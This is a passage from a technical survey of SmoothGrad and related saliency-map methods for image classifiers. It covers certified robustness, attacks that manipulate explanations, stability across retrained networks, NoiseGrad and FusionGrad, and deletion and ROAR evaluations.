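where d is the number of entries and p the confidence that every entry lies within c of its expected value. For a 224 by 224 colour image and 95 per cent confidence, 50 copies give c = 0.395. To show that one pixel will stay ahead of another, the certificate must subtract this margin twice, so their entries would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies instead, which reduces c to 0.031.

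### Certified rankings

Programs usually rescale heatmaps before displaying them, so Levine and colleagues certified the ranking of the entries rather than their values. Their certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of the K highest-ranked entries will stay in the top K after any change to the image of length at most ρ.

Levine and colleagues first tried a version of SmoothGrad that takes absolute values and rescales each noisy map so that its largest entry is 1. Even with 8,192 copies, the certificates were practically worthless. Squared gradients did worse, and the best certificate covered 0.023 per cent of the top entries. This is probably because a few very large gradients push all the other entries towards zero after rescaling, leaving hardly any gap between them. They found that capping the largest 1 per cent of the entries and setting the small ones to zero was enough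 to give useful certificates.

Their main remedy, Sparsified SmoothGrad, discards the sizes of the gradients before averaging. For each noisy copy, it sets a fixed fraction of the gradient's entries, those largest in absolute value, to 1 and the rest to 0. It then averages the results, so an entry of 0.8 means that the gradient for that pixel value was among the largest in 80 per cent of the copies.

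With σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.03, an attacker can lower an entry's Φ⁻¹ value by at most ρ/σ = 0.2 and raise a rival's by the same amount. An entry of 0.8 has Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84, so it stays ahead of any rival whose Φ⁻¹ value is below 0.44, which corresponds to an entry below 0.67. Allowing for sampling error with 8,192 copies lowers this threshold to 0.60. With 50 copies the threshold is negative, so the certificate gives no guarantee.

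The overlap certificate combines many such comparisons. Suppose K is 100 and the 80th entry is certain to stay ahead of the 120th and everything below it. If fewer than 80 of the original top 100 remained, at least one of the first 80 would have dropped out and at least 21 new entries would have come in. At least one new entry would have come from below 120th place and overtaken one of the first 80. The certificate rules this out, so at least 80 of the original top 100 must remain.

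In 2019, Levine and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 and 64 ImageNet photographs, certifying the top 20 per cent of each map's entries against input changes of length 0.03. Sparsified SmoothGrad gave much larger certified overlaps than the rescaled version. But a change of that length can alter a single colour value by only about 8 brightness levels, even if no other value changes.

The certificate also applies to Sparsified SmoothGrad rather than the usual SmoothGrad map. Because Sparsified SmoothGrad discards the signs and sizes of the gradients before averaging, it is not the gradient of the smoothed model. It shows how often a pixel ranks among the top pixels, but not the rate at which the score changes.

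### Certificates for individual pixels

An overlap of 80 per cent does not tell a user which 80 per cent will survive. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They compute a heatmap for every noisy copy with any explanation method, label the top K per cent of pixels "important" and the others "unimportant", and count the labels. If a pixel has the same label in more than a share τ of all possible noisy copies, the smoothed map is certain to keep that label for any change to the image shorter than

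R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

Otherwise the method abstains on that pixel. Their standard settings were σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give R = 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10. They used 100 copies per image and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. At that error level, a single pixel needs the same label in at least 89 of the 100 copies to establish that the label's true share exceeds 75 per cent. When they raised τ to 0.95, the highest value they tried, every method's certification rate dropped to zero. Even 100 matching labels would be too few at that threshold, because a label with a true share of 95 per cent has a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing in all 100 copies, which is above the 0.1 per cent allowed.

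Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. SmoothGrad was not one of the 12, but their procedure for the plain gradient starts from the same noisy gradient maps that SmoothGrad averages. They could certify almost no pixels on the input image for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients. The gradient methods were similarly weak in robustness on ViT-B/16, a transformer, so the problem is not limited to the convolutional networks of the early papers.

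Nearly all pixels failed the stability test, which fits the 2017 conjecture that the speckle arises because gradients fluctuate sharply around an image. If a pixel ranks in the top half in some noisy copies and the bottom half in others, its brightness in any single gradient map is largely accidental. However, the noise here was much stronger than in the 2017 experiment, and requiring 89 copies out of 100 also rejects pixels whose rank is fairly consistent.

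Two other methods did much better on the same test. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network according to fixed rules, and RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes. RISE had the highest certification rate on the input image and LRP the second highest. Certifying RISE takes a lot of computation because it used 6,000 masks per heatmap, or 600,000 masked images for 100 noisy copies.

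A map can have a high certification rate and still be uninformative. Anani and colleagues also computed maps at the last spatial layer of each network, where the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest rates on the convolutional networks. Both methods produced almost constant grids at that layer. When the researchers arranged four photographs of different classes in a square, the certified pixels fell in the correct photograph no more often than chance. The plain gradient computed on the input image had very few certified pixels, but most of them fell in the correct photograph.

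### Images altered to change the explanation

The certificates cover only very small changes, so the evidence about larger ones comes from actual attacks. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how easy such attacks are without smoothing. They took a photograph of a dog and the heatmap of a cat, then adjusted the dog photograph step by step to minimise

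‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, g the network's output and x′ the altered photograph. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives to guide this search, so they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus during the search and tested the result on the original network.

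They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using a VGG-16 network. The predicted class never changed and the altered images looked almost the same as the originals, but the heatmaps closely resembled the targets. In one example, the heatmap shows a written sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the network. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction greatly but leaves the score unchanged. A ReLU network's surfaces have kinks, and averaging over noise rounds them off.

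They first tested SmoothGrad against this attack on images altered to fool the unsmoothed map. With only 10 noisy copies, SmoothGrad recovered more of the original explanation as the noise level rose. They then tested an attacker who knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map directly. This attack still worked much less well than the one on the unsmoothed map. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus for the explanation gave similar protection with a single gradient computation. For a single ReLU unit, the two methods are nearly equivalent, because the softplus gradient is the average ReLU gradient under noise with a bell-shaped distribution close to the Gaussian.

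In 2020, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues found further evidence for this. They attacked ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared the maps before and after each attack by the overlap of the top pixels, the correlation of the rankings, the shift in the map's centre of mass and the angle between the two maps. On most of these measures, SmoothGrad maps changed less than those from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Averaging over uniform noise also helped, so the benefit does not depend on the noise being Gaussian.

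A network with robust predictions does not necessarily have robust explanations. Levine and colleagues trained a small MNIST network to withstand attacks on its predictions. Its gradient maps looked good, but after an attack on the explanation they kept only 58.5 per cent of their top pixels, compared with 57.3 per cent for an ordinary network. Such an attack can alter the map without changing the predicted class, so training the network to keep its predictions stable does little to stop it.

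These experiments are a good reason to prefer SmoothGrad to the plain gradient where someone might tamper with the input. But they show only that particular attacks on networks from 2019 and 2020 did less damage, and the history of defences for predictions is a reason for caution about untried attacks. Ye and Farnia also warn against treating stability across training sets as evidence of this kind of robustness, because their definition and bounds don't cover deliberately altered images.

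### What robustness can cost

A map that ignores the image is perfectly robust, since no change to the image can affect it. Tan and Tian (2023) argue in *Robust Explanation for Free or at the Cost of Faithfulness* that robustness of this kind can reduce faithfulness.

The function |x| shows how robustness and accuracy can conflict. At x = 0.05 its slope is 1, which correctly predicts the effect of any change that does not take x below zero. With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad returns 0.38 because it averages in slopes of −1 from the other side of zero. At x = −0.05 it returns −0.38. The smoothed map moves gradually between these values, as the robustness bound requires, so it cannot reproduce the model's abrupt change in slope at zero. Raising σ makes the map more robust but less accurate about small changes.

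The same point makes the attacks harder to interpret. When an attacker alters a photograph so that its gradient map shows a cat, the network's gradient at the new image does have that pattern. The map is still correct about infinitely small changes, and the attack shows that it holds only over a short distance. Someone debugging the network may want the explanation to show that sensitivity. A doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis probably cares about larger changes, and for those a smoothed map may be both more robust and more faithful.

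The conflict disappears if the smoothed model also makes the predictions. Its behaviour changes gradually with the input, so a map that also changes gradually can be exactly right. But in the 2019 ImageNet results, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 67 to 44 per cent as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. Each prediction also requires running the network on many noisy copies of the input.

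## Stability across trained models, and noise added to the weights

Besides robustness to altered images, stability can mean that the map for a fixed image stays similar when the network changes. Two classifiers trained on the same data with the same settings usually reach nearly the same accuracy, but their gradient maps for the same photograph can be very different.

### How much two trainings differ

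Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and in random choices during training, such as the order of the images. All of them classified between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent of the validation images correctly. For each image, the researchers averaged the 30 gradient maps and calculated every pixel's standard deviation across the networks. They then compared the two:

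signal-to-noise ratio = ‖mean map‖ / ‖map of standard deviations‖

The average ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 1.7 times as large as what they had in common. If the networks deviate from the mean independently, a ratio of r implies that two of their maps have a cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²). Here the similarity is about 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical up to a scale factor.

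In a separate comparison, giving every network the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so differences in starting weights explain only part of the variation. Wider networks had higher ratios, while extra layers, ReLUs and max-pooling lowered them.

Woerl and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, but applied it to Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient, so the effect of adding noise is the difference between the last two columns.

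| Data and network | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.436 | 0.612 | 0.627 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 0.435 | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Imagenette, VGG19 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| Imagenette, ResNet18 | 0.589 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Imagenette, ResNet101 | 0.444 | 0.577 | 0.470 |

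Smoothing helped on CIFAR-10 but not on Imagenette, and no SmoothGrad ratio reached 1. The small differences are uncertain because the SmoothGrad results come from only 50 images per dataset. Only Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, had a ratio above 1.

Later studies of other gradient-based maps have found similar instability. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) is an extreme case because its networks learned to detect heat stress from molecular data on only 13 coral samples. When only the random seed changed, the features that gradients ranked highest overlapped no more than expected by chance, while a simple statistical test selected the same features every time.

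Coarser summaries tend to be more reproducible. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares networks that plan delivery routes. Separately trained copies agreed on the most important stop about half the time. They agreed on the most important group of features at least 95 per cent of the time for one type of network, but this fell to about 63 per cent for others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) likewise reports that correlations between the contributions of image regions stayed stable across training seeds.

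### Averaging over trained networks

Woerl and colleagues propose training many networks and averaging their maps. Averaging divides the random part of the maps by the square root of the number of networks, so the ratio rises about 5.5-fold with 30 networks and about sevenfold with 50. This would lift every ratio in the table well above 1, but it requires training dozens of networks.

For plain gradients, the averaged map is exactly the gradient of the networks' average class score, just as SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed model. It therefore explains an ensemble that sums the networks' scores and may not describe any single network.

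Adding noise to the input cannot replace averaging maps across trained networks. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in the data, and one network learns the score x₁ while another learns x₂. Their predictions agree on every example in the data. SmoothGrad returns (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second at every noise level, because each network uses a different feature. Averaging the two maps gives (0.5, 0.5), which correctly shows that both features carry information about the class but is wrong about each network.

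The maps of real networks probably disagree partly because the networks use different features and partly because of fluctuations that smoothing can remove. When Woerl and colleagues looked through maps from many networks, the networks seemed to focus on different features of the object, and the background noise also varied.

### The stability bound

Ye and Farnia studied how much of this disagreement input noise removes. The earlier result that models with nearly equal scores get nearly equal SmoothGrad maps explains why it should remove some. Their proof uses a version of it for the whole map. Let η be the root-mean-square difference between the class scores f and g of two networks over the noisy copies of an image. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, to the gradient-free form gives

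‖m_f(x) − m_g(x)‖ ≤ η/σ

where m_f and m_g are the two expected SmoothGrad maps. The guarantee is only as good as η, and networks trained on clean images may disagree considerably on noisy ones.

Ye and Farnia combine this inequality with a limit on how far training can drive two networks apart. They consider two training sets of n examples that differ in a single example, and define the stability error in terms of each map's distance from the average map over all possible training sets. It is the largest expected difference in that distance that swapping the one example can cause. Their bound for the plain gradient falls roughly as 1/n and rises with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad, they multiply it by a factor proportional to

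σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

Here β limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change as the weights change, and the learning rate at step t is at most c/t. The theorem gives the improvement by a factor of 1/σ described in the paper's introduction only when βc is close to zero. Doubling the noise divides the bound by 1.41 if βc = 1, and by 1.07 if βc = 9.

The factor is also not always below 1, although the paper describes it that way. If every layer's weight matrix has norm 1, the factor is below 1 only when σ exceeds 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of layers, so an 11-layer network needs σ above 0.1. The theorems give upper limits on the error, so a smaller limit for SmoothGrad doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller.

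The theory is more favourable to SmoothGrad than this comparison suggests. The bound for plain gradients, unlike the inequality for smoothed maps, requires an activation function whose slope changes gradually, which excludes ReLU.

### The fidelity bound

The second half of the theory concerns the fidelity error, the expected distance between the SmoothGrad map and the raw gradient map of the same network. For an input of m numbers, Ye and Farnia prove that it is at most

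Λσ√m

where Λ depends on the norms of the weight matrices. The bound grows in proportion to σ, and together with the stability bound it gives what they call a stability–fidelity trade-off.

At the usual noise levels this bound is too loose to be informative. Two maps within the paper's own limit on gradient length can be at most twice that limit apart. For a 224 by 224 colour image and σ = 0.15, σ√m is 58, so the bound is at least 58 times the limit if the network has at least two layers and every weight matrix has norm 1 or more.

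Ye and Farnia sometimes call fidelity "faithfulness", but they explain in a footnote that they mean faithfulness to the original saliency map. By this definition the raw gradient always has zero fidelity error, even in cases like the ripple example, where the smoothed map better predicts the effect of a larger change.

The same choice affects an additional experiment that trained ten networks on ten separate parts of ImageNet. As σ rose, the maps varied less between networks but moved further from the raw gradients, which the paper describes as lower variance but higher bias. Calling this bias treats each network's raw gradient as the truth, which is an odd standard for someone studying the data, because the same photograph would then have ten different truths.

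### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Retraining a network for every possible change to one training example would take too much computation, so Ye and Farnia trained pairs of networks on training sets with no images in common. They used ResNet34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 for ImageNet. On both datasets, as the noise level rose, the average distance between the two networks' saliency maps fell steadily, while the distance between smoothed and raw maps increased.

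They also compared maps from 512 ImageNet test images using two other measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures, and equals 1 when they are identical. The overlap score is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500 divided by the number in either. The smoothed maps used 15 per cent noise and 100 copies.

| Networks compared | Map | SSIM, raw → smoothed | Overlap, raw → smoothed |
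|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different training images | Plain gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| Same pair | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Same pair | Grad-CAM | 0.872 → 0.846 | 0.110 → 0.158 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | Plain gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
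| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Plain gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

The two models in the first three rows were trained on separate sets of 500,000 photographs. Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network than the ResNets. Smoothing increased the overlap in all 18 comparisons in the paper's tables. SSIM rose in 15 of them, stayed the same in one and fell in two.

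An overlap of 0.061 means two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and 0.122 means about 109. Two random selections of 500 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about five. Smoothing nearly doubled the number of top pixels shared by the ResNet50s' maps, but almost four in five were still different.

### Smaller gradients and shared edges

Smoothing can reduce the distance between two maps without making them agree, because averaging gradients with opposite signs makes each map shorter. Two unrelated maps of length 1 are typically 1.41 apart. If smoothing shrinks both to length 0.3, the distance falls to 0.42 even though they are still unrelated. Ye and Farnia define their stability error as a plain distance and don't mention dividing it by the length of the maps, so a drop in their distance curves could come from better agreement, shrinkage or both.

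The overlap score does not have this problem because it uses only the ranking of the pixels. SSIM is probably not affected much either, since the paper computes it on grey images with a fixed brightness range, which suggests that the maps had already been rescaled. But SSIM can be high even when the overlap is low. Grad-CAM has an SSIM of 0.872 and an overlap of only 0.110, and Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to its concentrated, block-like patterns.

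Shrinkage cannot explain the doubled overlap, but edges in the photograph might. Both networks receive the same photograph, so if smoothing makes each map follow its edges, the maps will agree more even if the networks have learned different things. Two networks that each picked 500 pixels at random from the same region of 4,350 pixels would share about 57. If that region shrank to 2,300 pixels, they would share about 109, so a smaller shared region alone could produce the reported increase. The region might be the object, in which case the agreement would be informative, but it might also be the strongest edges anywhere in the picture.

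Ye and Farnia did not include a control that would settle this. They could have compared a trained network's smoothed map with one from an untrained network, or with the output of an edge filter, which Hooker and colleagues used as a control in their pixel-removal tests. The signal-to-noise ratio used by Woerl and colleagues is less open to both objections, because shrinking every map equally leaves it unchanged, and edges that are positive in some networks and negative in others cancel in the mean. Adding noise to Integrated Gradients did not improve this ratio on Imagenette, although the data and method differ too much for a direct comparison.

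It is also unclear which version of SmoothGrad the experiments used. Ye and Farnia computed their maps with PAIR's library, which averages squared gradients by default, and they do not say whether they changed this setting. If they didn't, the gains in the table are for SmoothGrad-Squared, while the theorems are about the average of the unsquared gradients.

### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad

Bykov and colleagues compute a NoiseGrad map, which puts the noise in the weights instead of the image, in four steps:

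1. Choose a noise level σ_w and a number of noisy networks M.
2. Multiply every weight in the trained network by its own random number, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ_w.
3. Compute the gradient map of the original image with this altered network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh random numbers until there are M maps, and average them.

With σ_w = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 usually ends up between 0.3 and 0.7. As with SmoothGrad, the averaged map is the gradient of an average score, but the average is over altered networks instead of altered images. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) is on in the original network at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9. Noise of 0.2 in its two weights switches it off about 35 per cent of the time, so the averaged map includes gradients from both sides of the ReLU's bend.

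FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the network's weights. It runs N noisy copies of the image through each of M noisy networks and averages the N × M maps. In the paper's experiments, N = M = 10 was enough, for a total of 100 gradients.

The accuracy rule described earlier sets NoiseGrad's noise level so that the network loses 5 per cent of its margin over guessing. For FusionGrad, Bykov and colleagues recommend halving the noise levels each method would use alone. Their appendix describes a slightly different procedure, which fixes the input noise at 10 per cent and adjusts the weight noise until both together cause the 5 per cent loss.

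NoiseGrad takes longer to run than SmoothGrad because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels, and each weight needs its own random number. With 100 samples on a ResNet18, it was about 7.5 times slower for plain gradients and twice as slow for Integrated Gradients.

The table shows the results for maps based on plain gradients. The digit images are photographs with handwritten digits pasted onto them. Localization measures how many of the top-ranked pixels fall inside the box around the object. For faithfulness, the researchers repeatedly blackened 32 random pixels and correlated the sum of the map's entries at those pixels with the drop in the network's output. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map under small random changes to the image, so lower is better.

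| Test | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: localization | 0.732 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| Digits: faithfulness | 0.341 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Digits: sensitivity | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet: localization | 0.548 | 0.688 | 0.685 | 0.747 |
| ImageNet: faithfulness | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.041 |
| ImageNet: sensitivity | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

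The clearest gains are in sensitivity. NoiseGrad locates objects about as well as SmoothGrad, and the two did equally well on the digits when Bykov and colleagues tuned each method's noise level. The improvements in faithfulness are small, and on ImageNet faithfulness is close to zero for all four maps. This may be partly because blackening 32 pixels, as the test does, barely changes a large photograph. The researchers also took absolute values of the maps, so a pixel that lowers the score counts the same as one that raises it.

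Adding noise to the input can also make a map worse. Adding SmoothGrad to GradientSHAP, an explanation method that already uses input noise, lowered its localization score on ImageNet from 0.577 to 0.478. NoiseGrad raised the score slightly, to 0.591.

Bykov and colleagues describe the noisy networks as rough samples from the range of networks that the training data would support. This suggests using NoiseGrad in place of training 30 networks, which would take more compute, but they did not test whether it brings the maps of separately trained networks closer together. It may not do so fully, because the noisy networks are all variations on one trained network, and a feature that this network does not use stays out of the map. In the example with two identical features, the network that uses only x₁ has a weight of zero on x₂, and multiplying zero by a random number still gives zero. NoiseGrad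 therefore returns (1, 0) for this network, just as SmoothGrad does.

### Changing the training instead

Another approach is to train a network whose plain gradients are already smoother. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. They also added a small block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. This block applies a Gaussian blur to the feature maps, passes the result through a learned mixing step, and adds it to the original features. After training, each saliency map requires only one gradient computation.

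They tested this on CIFAR-10, Imagenette and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Adversarial training made the maps change less when they added noise to the image, and the blur reduced the change further. On Imagenette, the blur also raised the plain gradient's score from 0.13 to 0.19 on a faithfulness test that removes the highest-ranked pixels. It slightly lowered Integrated Gradients' score on the same test on two of the three datasets.

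The results on a second stability measure were less favourable. This measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, so lower is better. On Imagenette, the plain gradient scored 2.74 with ordinary training, 2.88 with adversarial training and 2.77 with adversarial training plus the blur. The blur reversed most of the increase on Imagenette, but ordinary training scored best on all three datasets. The measure may penalise adversarial training, which shrinks the denominator by making the logits change less. It also divides each pixel's change by the pixel's original value, which gives very large results for maps with many entries near zero.

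The main drawback is lower accuracy. On Imagenette, accuracy fell from 96.3 per cent with ordinary training to 70.8 per cent with adversarial training and 66.6 per cent with both adversarial training and the blur. The clearer maps nevertheless increased people's trust in the less accurate networks. In a study with 65 graduate students, using images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, maps from the blurred networks received the highest ratings for trust in the classification, an average of 3.14 out of 5 compared with 2.02 for ordinary networks, although the blurred networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on those datasets.

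Bhusal and colleagues measured stability under changes to the image, so their results do not show whether two networks trained this way would produce similar maps. They also did not compare their maps with SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network. Because the method produces a new network, it cannot explain one already in use.

### Studying the data or debugging one network

Researchers sometimes train a network mainly to learn about its data. Ye and Farnia mention a study that used saliency maps to find which parts of a retinal photograph are related to anaemia. A pattern that disappears when the network is retrained is poor evidence about the disease. Averaging the maps over separately trained networks is the most direct way to make them more stable, and it can reveal several features that carry the same information when each network uses only one of them.

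Agreement among networks still doesn't prove that a pattern is real. If every photograph of a sick patient comes from the same camera, all the networks may learn to recognise the camera, and their average map will show it clearly. Training on separate halves of the dataset won't expose the problem, because both halves have the same flaw, so researchers would need images from another source.

A map used to find out why a particular network made a mistake, however, should come from that network alone, even if retraining would produce a different map. Suppose that 3 of 30 networks rely on a watermark and the other 27 ignore it. In the average map, the watermark appears at a tenth of its strength in those three, so a developer who has deployed one of them could easily miss the cause of its errors.

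Ye and Farnia conclude that debugging calls for higher fidelity and therefore less smoothing. That follows only if the developer cares about tiny changes to the image. Removing the watermark is a much larger change, and the developer can test its effect directly by covering the watermark and checking whether the network still makes the mistake.

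## Tests that change or remove pixels

Covering a suspected watermark tests one guess about one image. Researchers use the same idea to score and compare explanation methods by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how quickly the network's output falls.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard versions of these tests, deletion and insertion, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines formally. The deletion score starts from the intact image, removes pixels in order from highest ranked to lowest, and records the class score after each step. The area under the curve should be small. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy and restores pixels in the same order, so its area should be large. Neither score requires training or human labels.

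Both depend on what replaces a missing pixel, as Sarpong and Commey point out. For example, the linear score 3x₁ + x₂ is 1.3 for an image with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. If black (0) replaces deleted pixels, deleting x₁ lowers the score to 1.0 and deleting x₂ lowers it to 0.3. If white (1) replaces them, deleting x₁ raises the score to 4 and deleting x₂ changes nothing.

The gradient ranks x₁ first in either case. For a linear model, SmoothGrad produces the same map as the gradient, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also notes, so the two methods get the same scores whatever the replacement value. Any difference between them in a deletion test must come from the network's nonlinearity or from sampling error.

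### Lost information and unfamiliar images

Deleting pixels can lower a network's accuracy because the pixels carried information the network needed, or because the network was never trained on images full of grey holes. Hooker and colleagues measured how much the second reason matters. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Retraining recovered all but 13 of the 76 points, so most of the original fall came from the network's unfamiliarity with altered images.

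They made the same argument with artificial data. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and they fitted a linear model by least squares. They then deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

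This example supports retraining less clearly than it seems. Every feature also contains a noise term that all 16 share, typically ten times as strong as the signal. The model can cancel this noise by subtracting features from one another, so it gives weight to the uninformative features too. Deleting them brings the noise back, so the original model fails. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The deletion test correctly identified what the original model depended on, while retraining showed which features carried information about the label.

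### Remove and retrain

ROAR, short for remove and retrain, applies this idea to photographs:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.

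A lower final accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks and three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They evaluated 18 ways of ranking pixels, built on the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad each used 15 noisy copies. Two controls ranked pixels without using the network, one at random and the other with an edge filter. They produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

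The table gives accuracies for maps based on the plain gradient. It also includes a companion test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy is better. In every column, the new network receives only a tenth of the pixels. On intact images, accuracy was 66.65 per cent on Birdsnap and 84.54 per cent on Food-101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food-101, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 10% kept |
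|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

SmoothGrad did worse on the removal test than a single gradient map, which did worse than random. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the retrained network lost less than two points of accuracy on either dataset. Using SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad to choose the pixels eliminated most of the accuracy. On ImageNet, removing half the pixels left accuracy at 41.55 per cent with SmoothGrad-Squared and 39.23 per cent with VarGrad, compared with 69.13 per cent for random removal and 70.97 per cent for the plain gradient. Removing 90 per cent left accuracy at about 11 per cent with SmoothGrad-Squared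 and 10 per cent with VarGrad.

Guided backpropagation was an exception to SmoothGrad's poor results. Smoothing improved its removal score on Birdsnap from 59.76 to 47.71 per cent at the highest level of removal, but random removal was still better. Smoothed guided backpropagation beat random removal on all three datasets when a tenth of the pixels were removed. The paper's summary that SmoothGrad is no better than a single estimate therefore holds only for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

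### How much squaring explains

The two SmoothGrad columns for each dataset are oddly similar. On Birdsnap, accuracy was 65.02 per cent with the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest and 64.64 per cent with the tenth it ranked highest. Both were more than 26 points above the accuracy with a random tenth.

The sign of the gradient probably explains part of this. For the linear score 5x₁ − 5x₃, which does not depend on a third input, x₂, SmoothGrad returns (5, 0, −5), so it ranks x₁ first, x₂ second and x₃ last. Removing the top two leaves x₃, which matters as much as x₁. If the same happens in a photograph, removing the top 90 per cent of a signed map leaves the pixels with the most negative gradients, which can be highly informative.

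As a control, Hooker and colleagues squared a single map before ranking the pixels, which gives the same order as taking absolute values. This made every base method slightly better than random. For guided backpropagation at 90 per cent removal, the gain was 8.43 percentage points. Ignoring the sign therefore fixes the failure of single maps, but SmoothGrad-Squared does far better, leaving accuracy on Birdsnap about 26 points lower than removing pixels at random did.

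The remaining gain must come from combining many noisy maps without letting their gradients cancel. VarGrad, which leaves out the mean gradient, did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared, so the variance alone is enough to produce the result.

The paper's table of accuracies omits the ranking by SmoothGrad with absolute values taken after averaging, which is how Smilkov and colleagues displayed their heatmaps for photographs in 2017. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of averaging signed gradients from the effect of ranking negative averages last. The results are strong evidence against ranking pixels by the signed average, but weaker evidence about the heatmaps that most SmoothGrad users look at.

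### What the winners found

In ROAR, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, and the shape of the removed region strongly affects the results of a test with retraining. So their results may not show that they find the pixels the network uses.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a retrained network can learn to fill in small holes. Even when 90 per cent of the pixels are deleted at random, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one pixel survives in the 5 by 5 square around a deleted pixel away from the border. In the middle of a large deleted block, the network has no nearby pixels to work from. A map that marks the object as one solid region will therefore do well in ROAR even if it is made without using the network, for example by outlining every bird in Birdsnap by hand.

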